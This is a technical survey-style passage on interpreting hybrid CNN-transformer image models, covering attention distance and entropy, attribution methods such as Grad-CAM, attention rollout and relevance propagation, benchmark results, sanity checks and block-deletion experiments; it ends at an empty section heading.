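| Where the head puts its weight | Distance | Entropy | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on the token itself and the next two to the right | 6.4 px | 1.16 bits | 6.4 px |
| 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on the tokens 8, 9 and 10 places to the right | 134.4 px | 1.16 bits | 134.4 px |
| 0.5 each on the tokens 6 places to the left and right | 96 px | 1 bit | 0 px |
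| Equal weights on all tokens, for a token near the middle | 86 px | 7.61 bits | 11 px |

The second head attends to only three tokens, but they are far away. It has the same entropy as the first head and a longer attention distance than the head that covers the whole image. A plot of distance alone could make it look like the most global of the four.

Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches*, may have found heads of this kind in transformers that treat every pixel as a token. They found large offsets in the first layer and suggest that the attention there could still be small and focused. They interpret attention distance as the size of a head's receptive field. Strictly, attention distance doesn't measure size, because the average distance to a set of points is never less than the distance to their average position, so a head with a large offset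 has a large attention distance however small the area it attends to. Entropy is a better guide to size, as is the spread of the attention around its own centre, which is about 11 pixels for both of the first two heads in the table.

### The hybrid result

The main direct evidence from hybrids is a pair of plots in the original Vision Transformer paper (Dosovitskiy et al.), which show the attention distance of every head in a pure ViT and in a hybrid with a ResNet in front. The plots have 16 heads per block, so these must be the "Large" networks with 24 blocks, not R50+ViT-B/16. Some heads in the low blocks of the pure ViT had consistently short distances, but this strongly local attention was less pronounced in the hybrid. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), a survey, describes the same plots as showing a mixture of short and long distances in the early blocks of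 both networks, with a wider mixture in the pure ViT.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest that the local heads may serve a similar function to the early layers of a convolutional network. If so, the hybrid needs fewer of them because its ResNet already performs that function. An experiment by Raghu and colleagues on pure ViTs supports the suggested similarity. They divided the heads of the first block into groups, from the most local to the most global, and used CKA to compare each group's output with the lower layers of a ResNet. Similarity fell steadily as attention distance grew.

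The hybrid's accuracy also fits this reading. A shortage of local heads can also be a symptom of poor training. Raghu and colleagues found that large ViTs trained only on ImageNet, without the much bigger dataset, had no local heads in their early layers and were much less accurate. But the hybrid had the same training setup as the pure ViT and was no less accurate. After the same amount of training, R50+ViT-L/16 reached 86.6% on ImageNet and the pure ViT-L/16 reached 86.3%. With twice as much training, both reached 87.1%.

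At least two other explanations are possible. The first is that, as in the CKA prediction above, the hybrid's block 1 may correspond to a middle block of a pure ViT, where attention distances are generally longer. In that case, all the heads in block 1, including the global ones, should resemble those of a middle block. If the ResNet has instead replaced only the local heads, the global heads should still resemble those of the pure ViT's first block.

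The second possibility is that a head's attention distance rises even though its function has not changed. Neighbouring tokens in the hybrid summarise overlapping areas, so their keys are probably similar, and similar keys receive similar weights. A head that would give the query token a weight of 0.7 in a pure ViT might give it 0.4 in the hybrid and spread the rest over its neighbours. Measuring how similar neighbouring keys are in each network would show whether this is plausible.

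Putting convolution first does not always remove local attention. Min, Zhao and colleagues (2022) built the *Peripheral Vision Transformer* with five convolutional layers before its first block and a small convolution inside every block, yet its early heads still attended mostly to nearby positions. Each attention weight includes a learned factor that depends only on position. This factor was set to be local in early blocks and global in late ones at the start of training, so the early locality may be partly left over from these starting values. Without the factor, attention in the early layers was spread over the whole image.

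The amount of convolution also differs. If each of the four 3 × 3 layers at the start of Min and colleagues' network halves the grid, its tokens each cover only 31 pixels across, compared with 363 in R50+ViT-B/16. Local attention might therefore fade gradually as more convolution comes before it. Training several hybrids that differ only in the number of convolutional layers before the first block would test this. The original comparison is only suggestive because it relies on one pair of networks and a qualitative description of a plot.

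### Why distance understates a hybrid's reach

At the same attention distance, a hybrid reaches further in pixels than a pure ViT. If each token in a first-block head attends only to itself, the attention distance is 0 in both models. The token covers 16 × 16 pixels in a pure ViT-B/16, but in R50+ViT-B/16 it already summarises a much larger area. If a token instead attends equally to itself and the one next to it, the attention distance is 8 pixels in both models. The pure ViT then draws on a strip 32 pixels wide, while a hybrid whose tokens have an effective field 100 pixels wide (an invented figure) draws on one 116 pixels wide.

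Attention distance in a hybrid therefore measures how far attention extends the area convolution has already covered. Calculating the gradient-based effective receptive field after each block is a better way to compare the total reach of two networks.

A hybrid by Djoumessi and colleagues, which classifies photographs of the retina, offers another way around the problem. Its convolutional part can be either ResNet-50 or BagNet-33, whose receptive field is only 33 pixels wide. In the BagNet version, information from beyond those 33 pixels reaches a token almost entirely through the transformer, so attention distance is a much better measure of reach. The small receptive field had little effect on accuracy. On diabetic eye disease, the BagNet version scored 86.0% and the ResNet version 85.4%. On age-related damage to the retina, the BagNet version scored 76.8% and the ResNet version 78.6%.

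### What attention weights leave out

Even a correct attention distance describes only the attention weights. A head multiplies each weight by a token's value vector, so a large weight on a very short value vector contributes almost nothing. With the earlier weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and value vectors of lengths 1, 1 and 10, the contributions have lengths 0.7, 0.2 and 1.0. Weighting the average by these lengths instead raises the distance from 6.4 to 18.5 pixels. This version is easy to compute, but it still ignores the matrix that mixes the heads' outputs.

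Attention distance also ignores the skip connection. In a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, Raghu and colleagues compared the length of the vector on the skip path with the length of what each sublayer added to it. In the first half of the network, the sublayers added relatively large amounts to the image tokens, while the class token passed through mostly unchanged. The pattern reversed in the second half. Late heads may attend across the whole image, but they add little to the image tokens compared with what those tokens already contain. Their wide reach may matter mainly for the class token, which the usual distance plots leave out.

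By the late blocks, a token also contains information that earlier attention heads added from other parts of the image. A large attention weight on the token over a dog's ear therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the head is using information about the ear.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) describes a few tokens that badly distort attention maps in some transformers. These tokens have unusually long vectors and mostly appear over uninformative background, such as plain sky. The network seems to reuse them to store information about the whole image, so strong attention to a patch of sky doesn't necessarily mean that the sky matters. The paper's remedy is to train the network with a few extra tokens, called registers, which belong to no image position and can store this information instead.

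Tokens like these can also inflate attention distance. If every token gives half its weight to one such token in a corner of a 14 × 14 grid, the average distance is at least 80 pixels, wherever the rest of the attention goes. Plotting the lengths of the token vectors after each block shows whether a hybrid has these outliers. If it does, the distances need recalculating without them.

### Reach and level

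Min and colleagues summarise earlier work as showing that early attention captures fine geometric detail locally, while late attention identifies semantics and context across the whole image. Attention distance supports only the claim that early attention is local and late attention is global.

How far a block looks and what level of information it carries need separate tests. Nguyen and colleagues used the central pixel of each image as the query and plotted its attention in the first four layers of their pixel-level transformers. In their examples, the attention was already concentrated on the foreground object, including parts far from the query. They point out that low-level signals such as colour can be enough to separate an object from its background. A head could therefore attend across a whole dog by matching the colour of its fur, without any information about dogs.

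A head's reach can still affect what it can do. *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares full attention with attention confined to separate windows of the image, and finds that the windows weaken the heads' specialisation in different kinds of content. ("Hybrid" in the title refers to mixing windowed and full attention, not to convolution.) Measuring this specialisation requires scoring attention by the objects it falls on instead of by distance.

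### Is attention an explanation?

The long-running dispute over whether attention weights explain a network's output began with language models. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that the weights in text classifiers often correlated only weakly with other measures of each word's importance. They could also often find very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, which makes it hard to see how either set could be the reason for the prediction.

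Wiegreffe and Pinter objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each example, while a real network learns its weights together with all its other parts. They instead trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention. When they used each set of weights to guide a simpler classifier, the original weights were more useful than the alternatives, which suggests that the original weights had captured something real about the task. They also argued that the existence of a second explanation doesn't make the first one wrong, and that how much it matters depends on whether one wants a plausible account of the prediction or the only correct one.

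I think both sides have a point, but they are partly answering different questions. Jain and Wallace's results are a good reason not to treat an attention weight as a measure of importance without a further test. Attention distance is still meaningful, because it describes where a head gets its information, even if changing the weights would barely affect the output.

Djoumessi and colleagues repeat the objection for vision transformers. An attention map is the same for every class, and it shows relationships between patches, not how much each patch contributes to the prediction. Yet in their hybrid, the attention maps correlated strongly with maps of the evidence for the predicted class, especially in versions trained to keep that evidence sparse. This may not carry over to R50+ViT-B/16, which classifies from the class token alone. Their network keeps the layout of the image until the end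 and averages a map of evidence to make its prediction.

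## Tracing a final output back to regions of the image

Attribution methods try to measure how much each part of the image contributes to the answer, which attention maps don't show. They take one output, such as the score F_c(x) that a network gives to class c for image x, and assign every region of the image a share of it. In a hybrid, the path from the score back to the pixels runs through the transformer blocks, the projection to tokens and the convolutional stages, and some popular methods cover only part of it.

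### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest method, saliency, measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly:

M = |∂F_c / ∂x|

The gradient of an output with respect to the pixels can be computed for any hybrid, because automatic differentiation handles both convolution and attention. But the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a pixel, which can differ from how much the pixel contributed. Suppose a score rises with a pixel's brightness until the brightness reaches 1 and then stays flat. At a brightness of 2 the gradient is 0, even though the brightness raised the score.

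Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image x′, often plain black, to the real image:

M = (x − x′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F_c(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the pixel gets 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is how much it raised the score. Over a whole image, the values add up to F_c(x) − F_c(x′). The values depend heavily on the baseline. With a black baseline, x − x′ is 0 for every black pixel, so the black fur of the dog in the garden photograph gets no credit, however much the network relies on it.

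One variant, input×gradient, multiplies the gradient by the pixel value without integrating along a path. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, VarGrad computes the gradient's variance over those copies, and GradientSHAP averages over several baselines.

### Grad-CAM at successive stages

Grad-CAM works on a layer's activations instead of the pixels. If Aᵏ is the grid of activations in channel k, the method averages the gradient over all Z positions to get one weight per channel, then adds up the weighted channels:

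α_k = (1/Z) Σ ∂F_c / ∂Aᵏ(i, j)

M = ReLU(Σ α_k Aᵏ)

ReLU sets negative values to zero. With two channels whose weights are 0.5 and −0.2, a position with activations of 4 and 5 scores 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.

In R50+ViT-B/16, this gives one map after each convolutional stage, on grids 56, 28 and 14 positions wide. The transformer part can give more maps if the image tokens are put back in their places on the 14 × 14 grid. The map from the end of block 12 is blank, however, because the classifier uses only the class token, so the gradient at the image tokens leaving that block is exactly zero. For a pure ViT with the same design, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) took the map from the normalisation at the start of the last block.

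Averaging the gradient over positions assumes that a channel counts for or against the class in the same way everywhere. This is plausible for a late channel that responds to dog faces, but less so for an edge channel after stage 1, because the same vertical edge could support "dog" on the muzzle and count against it on the fence. These effects would partly cancel in the average, so a faint map at an early stage is poor evidence that the stage matters little. Multiplying the gradient by the activation at each position before summing over channels avoids this problem but tends to give noisier maps.

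### Attention rollout for three tokens and two blocks

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, follows the attention weights through all the blocks. It averages each block's weights over the heads to get a matrix A_L, mixes this equally with the identity matrix I to represent the skip connection, and multiplies the results together:

R_L = ½(A_L + I) R_{L−1}, with R₀ = I

Take a class token, a token over the ball and a token over the dog, with these invented weights, listed in that order:

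| Row | Attention weights | After mixing with the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1, class token | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Block 1, ball token | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 |
| Block 1, dog token | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
| Block 2, class token | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 |

The calculation uses only the class token's row of block 2, because the classifier reads that token. The ball's share is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.29. The dog's is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31, and the remaining 0.40 belongs to the class token's own starting value. Judged by block 2 alone, the dog would seem to matter three times as much as the ball. Rollout gives them nearly equal shares because the class token had already taken in information from the ball in block 1.

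A rollout map stays the same when the target category changes, as *Protego* (2025) points out, so it can't show why the network answered "dog" instead of "ball". Rollout also leaves out the value vectors and the MLPs. Another weakness is that it mixes attention equally with the identity (which represents the skip path), while Raghu and colleagues found that late blocks add little to the image tokens compared with what the skip path carries. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, observed that rollout often emphasises irrelevant tokens. Their method weights each attention matrix by its gradient and its relevance to the chosen class, so the map changes with the class.

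### From the token grid to the pixels

Rollout ends at the tokens that enter block 1. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) describes the usual last step for a ViT, which arranges the class token's row as a 14 × 14 grid and smoothly enlarges it to 224 × 224 pixels. This is reasonable in a pure ViT-B/16, because each token starts as one 16 × 16 pixel square. In R50+ViT-B/16, a token entering block 1 can depend on an area up to 363 pixels wide, so assigning its score to one square may misplace the evidence.

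The convolutional part therefore needs its own tracing step. One option is to combine rollout with the gradient-based effective receptive field. If r_i is token i's rollout score and S_i(p) is the share of that token's sensitivity that falls on pixel p, then

M(p) = Σ r_i S_i(p)

Suppose the dog token has a score of 0.31 and 40% of its sensitivity falls within its own square. That square then gets about 0.12 from this token, and the other 0.19 is spread over the area around it. This is still a rough estimate, because S_i measures what affects the whole token, including parts the classifier doesn't use.

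The original MobileViT is harder to trace with rollout because it alternates convolution and attention. Rollout would have to stop at every convolution and start again after it. Gradients and occlusion avoid this problem because they work across the whole network at once.

### Relevance propagation through attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the class score among the activations of the last layer, then divides each of those shares among the layer before, and continues down to the pixels. The total should stay the same at every step. For a linear or convolutional layer that computes z_j = Σ x_i w_ji, Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, give the basic rule as

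R_{i←j} = x_i w_ji / (z_j + ε) · R_j

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If inputs of 2 and 1 have weights of 3 and −2, the output is 4, and a relevance of 4 divides into 6 and −2.

Attention needs extra rules because it multiplies two things that both depend on the image, the attention weights and the values. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, sends half the relevance to each. The values' half goes to the tokens that the head attended to. The other half continues back through the softmax to the queries and keys, so tokens also get credit for steering attention. If x_i is a score before the softmax, s_i the resulting weight and R_i the relevance of that weight, the score receives

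x_i (R_i − s_i Σ R_j)

This formula comes from a linear approximation and can lose relevance. If the scores are 2 and 1 and the first weight has one unit of relevance, the formula passes back 0.54 and −0.27, a total of only 0.27. The other 0.73 goes to the approximation's constant term. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes an older variant, CP-LRP, that treats the attention weights as fixed and sends all the relevance through the values. This avoids passing relevance through the softmax, but a token that matters only because it affects the attention weights then receives no relevance.

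Skip connections need a rule too, and the choice affects any claim about which layer contributed most to the output. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026), which applies LRP to a weather model, splits relevance equally between the two paths. Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing it in proportion to the size of each path's contribution. If the skip path contributes 9 and an MLP contributes 1, the MLP gets half the relevance under the first rule and a tenth under the second.

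The main advantage of LRP for a hybrid is that it can trace relevance from the tokens back through the convolutional stages without a separate method. The projection between them is a linear layer, so LRP's basic rule applies to it and to the convolutional stages.

### Covering parts of the image

Occlusion covers a region, often with a grey square, and records how far the score falls:

M(region) = F_c(x) − F_c(x with the region covered)

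Covering parts of the image and measuring how the output changes requires no access to the network's internals, so it works with any architecture. RISE covers many random combinations of regions and averages the masks, weighting each by the network's score for the part of the image left visible. LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels, covers different combinations of them, and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores.

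Covering one region at a time can miss redundant evidence. If either ear is enough for the network to recognise a dog, covering each ear in turn changes nothing, so both appear irrelevant. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) instead searches for the smallest sets of patches that preserve at least 90% of the network's confidence. It divides each of 5,000 images into a 7 × 7 grid and blurs everything outside the set, which avoids the sharp edges that a grey square would add.

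| Network | Sets found per image | Patches per set |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| DeiT-S, a pure transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| DeiT-S trained to imitate a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 |
| LeViT-256 | 12.6 | 5.5 |

LeViT-256 is a hybrid because it begins with convolutional layers and continues with attention, although Jiang and colleagues list it with the transformers. It needed fewer patches than the other networks to reach a confident answer, and more alternative sets of patches were sufficient. This may have little to do with its layout, because LeViT-256 was also trained to imitate a convolutional network, and the same training shifted DeiT-S's results in the same direction. Whatever the cause, a single occlusion map would leave out much of the evidence that LeViT-256 can use.

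### Thirteen methods on eight networks

The most direct evidence on how these methods behave in a hybrid is the benchmark that Nishankar and colleagues published in August 2026. They ran 13 methods on a ResNet-50, a pure ViT-B/16 and six more recent designs, always explaining the class that the network predicted. The 1,000 test images came from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet that marks the exact outline of each object. The main measures were:

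- Pointing: how often the map's highest point falls inside a box around the object. A random point scores 0.61.
- Share on object: how much of the map's total falls inside the exact outline. A random map scores 0.18.
- Instability: how much the map changes when the image changes slightly, so lower is better.
- Faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimate: two measures of whether altering highly scored pixels changes the output more.
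- Sparseness: how concentrated the map is.

The network they label a hybrid is MobileViT-v2. Its results were:

| Method | Pointing | Share on object | Instability | Faithfulness correlation | Faithfulness estimate | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.804 | 0.018 | 0.044 | 0.474 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.90 | – | 0.858 | −0.011 | 0.011 | 0.614 |
| Input×gradient | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.917 | −0.037 | 0.043 | 0.643 |
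| SmoothGrad | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.275 | 0.023 | −0.037 | 0.362 |
| VarGrad | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.805 | −0.030 | 0.021 | 0.647 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.88 | – | 0.950 | −0.010 | 0.020 | 0.630 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.211 | −0.001 | −0.005 | 0.496 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.226 | −0.036 | 0.005 | 0.452 |
| Occlusion | 0.92 | – | 1.019 | 0.030 | −0.014 | 0.498 |
| RISE | 0.90 | – | 0.444 | −0.002 | 0.134 | 0.036 |
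| LIME | 0.90 | – | 1.501 | 0.012 | 0.037 | 0.781 |
| Attention rollout | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| AttnLRP | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |

Grad-CAM's perfect pointing score overstates how well it locates objects. Only 55% of its map fell on the object, and no method exceeded 60% on any network. The objects are mostly large and central, so a map that always peaks near the middle scores well. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fixed blob, identical for every image, reaches the top of the pointing scale.

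Grad-CAM and integrated gradients show how much the results depend on the network:

| Network | How positions exchange information | Grad-CAM, pointing | Grad-CAM, share on object | VarGrad, share on object | Integrated gradients, pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolution | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| ViT-B/16 | Full attention | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Swin-B | Attention within shifting windows | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
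| PVT-v2-B2 | Attention to a shrunken grid | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| MaxViT-S | Local attention plus a sparse grid across the image | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| MobileViT-v2 | Convolution and attention | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | Linear attention | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | Linear attention | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.90 |

Linear attention avoids computing a weight for every pair of tokens, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The rank correlation of the methods' pointing scores between two networks averaged only 0.35 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48), and was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. A method that does best on a convolutional network is therefore not a safe choice for every transformer.

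MobileViT-v2's results, however, were much like the ResNet's. For share on object, VarGrad and Grad-CAM tied for first and Grad-CAM++ came third on both networks, and no method's score differed by more than 0.03 between the two. So the general finding that rankings don't carry over is weakest for MobileViT-v2, the only network that the benchmark calls a hybrid.

That label is narrower than the definition used here. MaxViT and EfficientViT also combine convolution with attention, so the benchmark includes at least three kinds of hybrid. Grad-CAM's pointing score ranged from 0.55 to 1.00 among them, so knowing that a network is a hybrid doesn't help much in predicting whether Grad-CAM will work on it.

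Nishankar and colleagues attribute the failure on EfficientViT to linear attention. They confirmed that the network still has a final 7 × 7 grid, but found that activity there was spread more evenly than in Swin's (a relative variation of 0.29 against 0.56, over 20 images). But linear attention can't be the whole explanation, because the computation needed for attention in MobileViT-v2 also grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The networks range from about 9 to 88 million weights, so size could also contribute.

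Grad-CAM++ replaces the average gradient with a ratio of higher derivatives, whose denominator can come close to zero. On ViT-B/16, its pointing score was 0.49, below chance, and its instability averaged 17.2, compared with 0.19 on the ResNet. In a second run, it gave no usable map for 78 of 100 images on MaxViT. It was stable on MobileViT-v2. Plain Grad-CAM's instability on ViT-B/16 also varied, from 1.94 in the main test to 0.27 in the second run, which used different software.

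The faithfulness results are the most disappointing, because faithfulness matters most for a claim about what a network uses. Faithfulness correlation stayed between −0.072 and 0.085 everywhere. Some of these scores probably do differ from zero, since each is an average over 1,000 images and would have a standard error of about 0.007. Nishankar and colleagues call the scores noise, but they compare the range with the spread between single images, about 0.23, which is too harsh a test for an average. Even so, the methods kept no consistent order across networks (p = 0.57). The faithfulness estimate separated the methods a little better, with p = 0.055 after correction for testing five measures.

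Other tests can distinguish the methods. On CLIP-H, a large pure transformer, *LibraGrad* (2024) reports faithfulness scores of 50.2 for integrated gradients, 57.2 for rollout and 63.8 for AttnLRP. A random map scores 50.0 on the same measure. This report has no comparable result for a hybrid.

The methods also differ in speed. Most gradient methods and both forms of Grad-CAM took 21 to 40 milliseconds per image, while integrated gradients took 480, RISE took 670 and occlusion took 11,000.

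### Whether newer rules lift the limit

The benchmark reports rollout and AttnLRP only for ViT-B/16. Rollout needs a class token with attention to every position, which none of the benchmark's six newer networks has, and AttnLRP's published software has no rules for their kinds of attention. On ViT-B/16, rollout was the most stable method (0.090), but a map that is nearly the same for every image would also be very stable. Rollout pointed to the object only 64% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 83% for AttnLRP.

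These limits come from particular kinds of attention, not from combining attention with convolution. R50+ViT-B/16 has a class token and ordinary attention in all twelve blocks, so both methods apply to its transformer part. Unlike the original MobileViT, MobileViT-v2 computes one attention score per token instead of one for each pair of tokens, so rollout has no attention matrix to multiply.

*HiLRP* (September 2026), which has the same first author as the benchmark, extends relevance propagation to most of the missing designs. It breaks attention and downsampling into four types of operation: linear maps, products of two image-dependent quantities, normalisations or gates, and rearrangements. Each type has one rule that preserves the total relevance. Moving tokens between windows, for example, is a rearrangement, so it needs no rule of its own. The method's pointing score on EfficientViT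 was 0.97.

The paper also shows that checking whether a relevance map points to the object is not enough to validate the method. When the researchers applied older rules to five of these networks and used plain gradients where a rule was missing, the total relevance either dropped to zero or grew several-fold. The maps still pointed to the object, so this usual check did not detect the failure.

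It is less clear whether the four rules cover MobileViT. The text of *HiLRP* says that convolutional hybrids with global normalisation, such as MobileViT, fall outside the rules and need an extension, but its overview of methods marks MobileViT as covered. The ResNet in R50+ViT-B/16 may need the same extension because it uses group normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from the whole grid. It would be wise to check that total relevance is conserved at each stage before interpreting the map.

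Lee and Millan Arias take a more general approach, defining rules for 47 basic operations rather than for whole layers. Their software could process 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in 15 varied networks. This makes it promising for hybrids, but their faithfulness tests on images used only VGG, a convolutional network, and a pure ViT.

### Networks built to be traced

Another approach is to change the network so that its own calculation provides the map. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, replace each weighted sum with

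B-cos(x; w) = ŵᵀx · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

where ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length 1 and cos(x, ŵ) measures how closely the input points in the same direction. With B = 2, an input of length 5 and a cosine of 0.6 gives 1.8, compared with 3 for an ordinary sum with the same weights. An input that points exactly the same way gives 5. Only close alignment produces a large output, so training pushes the weights to resemble patterns that matter for the task.

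For any one image, every layer then amounts to multiplying its input by a matrix. Multiplying the matrices together gives

F(x) = W(x) x

with no constant terms left over. The contribution of each pixel value to class c is the value times its entry in row c of W(x). Attention fits this scheme because, for a given image, the attention weights are also just a matrix.

Some transformers in this family are hybrids, with a stem of four convolutional layers. W(x) covers both the stem and the transformer blocks, so the map reaches the pixels in a single step. The same calculation gives a map for any unit in an intermediate layer, which is useful for comparing depths. Böhle and colleagues report that these maps beat other attribution methods on every architecture they tested, and that their most accurate networks exceeded 80% on ImageNet. The map shows exactly how the score for this image adds up,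 but W(x) changes whenever the image changes, so the map doesn't predict what would happen if someone covered the ball.

The retinal-image hybrid by Djoumessi and colleagues produces a map for each class as part of its prediction. After the attention part, a 1 × 1 convolution turns the vector at each position into one number per class. The network averages each class's numbers over the grid to get that class's score, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Each class's map therefore shows exactly how much each position contributes to its score. A penalty on the size of the numbers, λ Σ|A|, favors maps in which most positions are near zero. For diabetic eye disease, adding the penalty lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points in both the BagNet and the ResNet-50 versions.

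To test the maps, Djoumessi and colleagues used 81 retinal photographs with the damage already marked. They divided each photograph into 33-pixel squares and counted how many of the highlighted squares contained damage. The penalised BagNet version was clearly the most precise, ahead of the ResNet version and of Grad-CAM on a ViT. The test somewhat favours the BagNet, because the squares are the same size as its receptive field.

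They also removed the highest-scoring squares one by one and measured how fast the network's confidence fell. The BagNet version did best for diabetic disease, but the ResNet version did best for age-related damage, possibly because those lesions are larger. So the sharper maps from a small receptive field are not always more faithful.

The breakdown is exact only for the grid that enters the final average. By then, attention has already moved information between positions in the same window, so a high number over one spot could reflect damage elsewhere in the window, even in the BagNet version.

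### Randomising the weights

A map can look convincing because it follows the edges of objects, whatever the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes testing for this by replacing trained weights with random ones. The test can randomise the whole network, either all at once or layer by layer from the output, or it can randomise a single layer and keep the rest. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned.

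A second check is to train a new network on shuffled labels and compare its maps with the original ones. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that guided backpropagation, a variant of saliency that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, is one method whose maps do not depend on the network's weights.

Whether a saliency method passes the sanity check can depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the check with images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Ordinary gradients and guided backpropagation passed, because their maps highlighted the relevant object for the trained network but not for the random one. When an image has a single object in the middle, a trained and a random network may produce similar maps because there is nothing else to highlight.

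In R50+ViT-B/16, the layer-by-layer version would randomise block 12 first, then the earlier blocks, the projection and finally the three stages. If the map stayed almost the same until the stages were randomised, it would reflect the convolutional filters and nothing that the transformer part had learned. A map that changes at every step passes the check but could still be wrong, because passing shows only that the weights affect the map.

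### What the highlighted region contained

Even a faithful map shows only where in the image the evidence was. Suppose R50+ViT-B/16 classifies the garden photograph as "tennis ball" and every method highlights the ball. The network could have used the ball's yellow colour, round contour or fuzzy texture, or it could have recognised the whole object, and the map would look much the same in each case. A pixel map also doesn't show which layer extracted the evidence, since the score depends on every layer.

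Maps from several depths help to narrow this down. At stage 1, where each position covers a small area, a map that follows the ball's outline suggests that its edges matter, while one that fills the inside suggests that colour or texture does. Later maps show whether the evidence is still in the same place. If a map after block 10 highlights a patch of sky that the pixel map leaves dark, attention has probably moved information about the ball into that patch's token.

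To say anything about levels, the maps need to be combined with labels for the activations. If d is a direction of length 1 that a probe has linked to "yellow", a_i is the vector of token i, and g_i is the gradient of the class score with respect to that vector, then

C(yellow) = Σ (g_i · d)(a_i · d)

estimates how much of the score passes through that direction. Comparing it after each block with the same quantity for "round" would show whether the network's reliance shifts from colour to shape. The estimate has the usual weakness of gradients, and directions for correlated properties may overlap and count the same evidence twice.

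Recolouring the ball grey is a useful check because it changes the ball's colour but not its location or outline. If the score falls sharply, colour matters somewhere in the network. Finding out where requires a change inside the network, such as replacing one layer's activations with those from the grey version.

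## Removing or replacing parts of the network

A network can hold information that its output makes little use of. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) showed simple scatter plots to three vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Linear probes recovered the points' coordinates from the models' vision encoders with 100% accuracy. But when asked to list the coordinates in the most crowded plots, two of the three models got only about 20% right.

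To test whether the output depends on one layer, researchers have to change that layer, keep the image and all the other weights the same, and see whether the output changes. Probes, similarity scores and attention distances describe activations without testing their effect on the output. Gradients predict only the effect of very small changes, and covering part of the image alters every layer at once.

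### Deleting a block

The simplest intervention deletes a residual unit or transformer block from a trained network and leaves its skip connection in place, so y = x + F(x) becomes y = x. In R50+ViT-B/16, any residual unit or block can be deleted this way. The first convolution and the projection to tokens have no skip connection, so the network can't run without them.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted the 54 units of a 110-layer ResNet one at a time. Accuracy dropped modestly when they deleted a unit that does downsampling and hardly changed when they deleted any other. The accuracy of a 15-layer VGG, a convolutional network without skip connections, fell to chance whichever layer they deleted.

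Their explanation is that a signal can pass through or around each unit. Three units give 2³ = 8 routes from input to output, and deleting one leaves four. Deleting ten of the 54 units leaves 2⁴⁴ routes, and the error with ten deleted was about 20%. VGG has only one route, so deleting any layer breaks it.

Veit and colleagues also swapped pairs of units, so that later processing ran before earlier processing. The error rose smoothly with the amount of shuffling, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each unit needs the finished output of the one before it. However, they swapped only units whose arrays matched in size, so the experiment is weak evidence about the order of the stages.

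Pure Vision Transformers are similarly robust. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) reports that removing any single block except the first, or any single attention sublayer or MLP outside the first block, did not reduce accuracy much. Accuracy fell gradually as the researchers deleted more blocks at random, and it fell faster in smaller models. Deleting attention sublayers reduced accuracy more than deleting the same number of MLPs, although MLPs hold about two thirds of a block's weights.

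### Attention at the end of a stage

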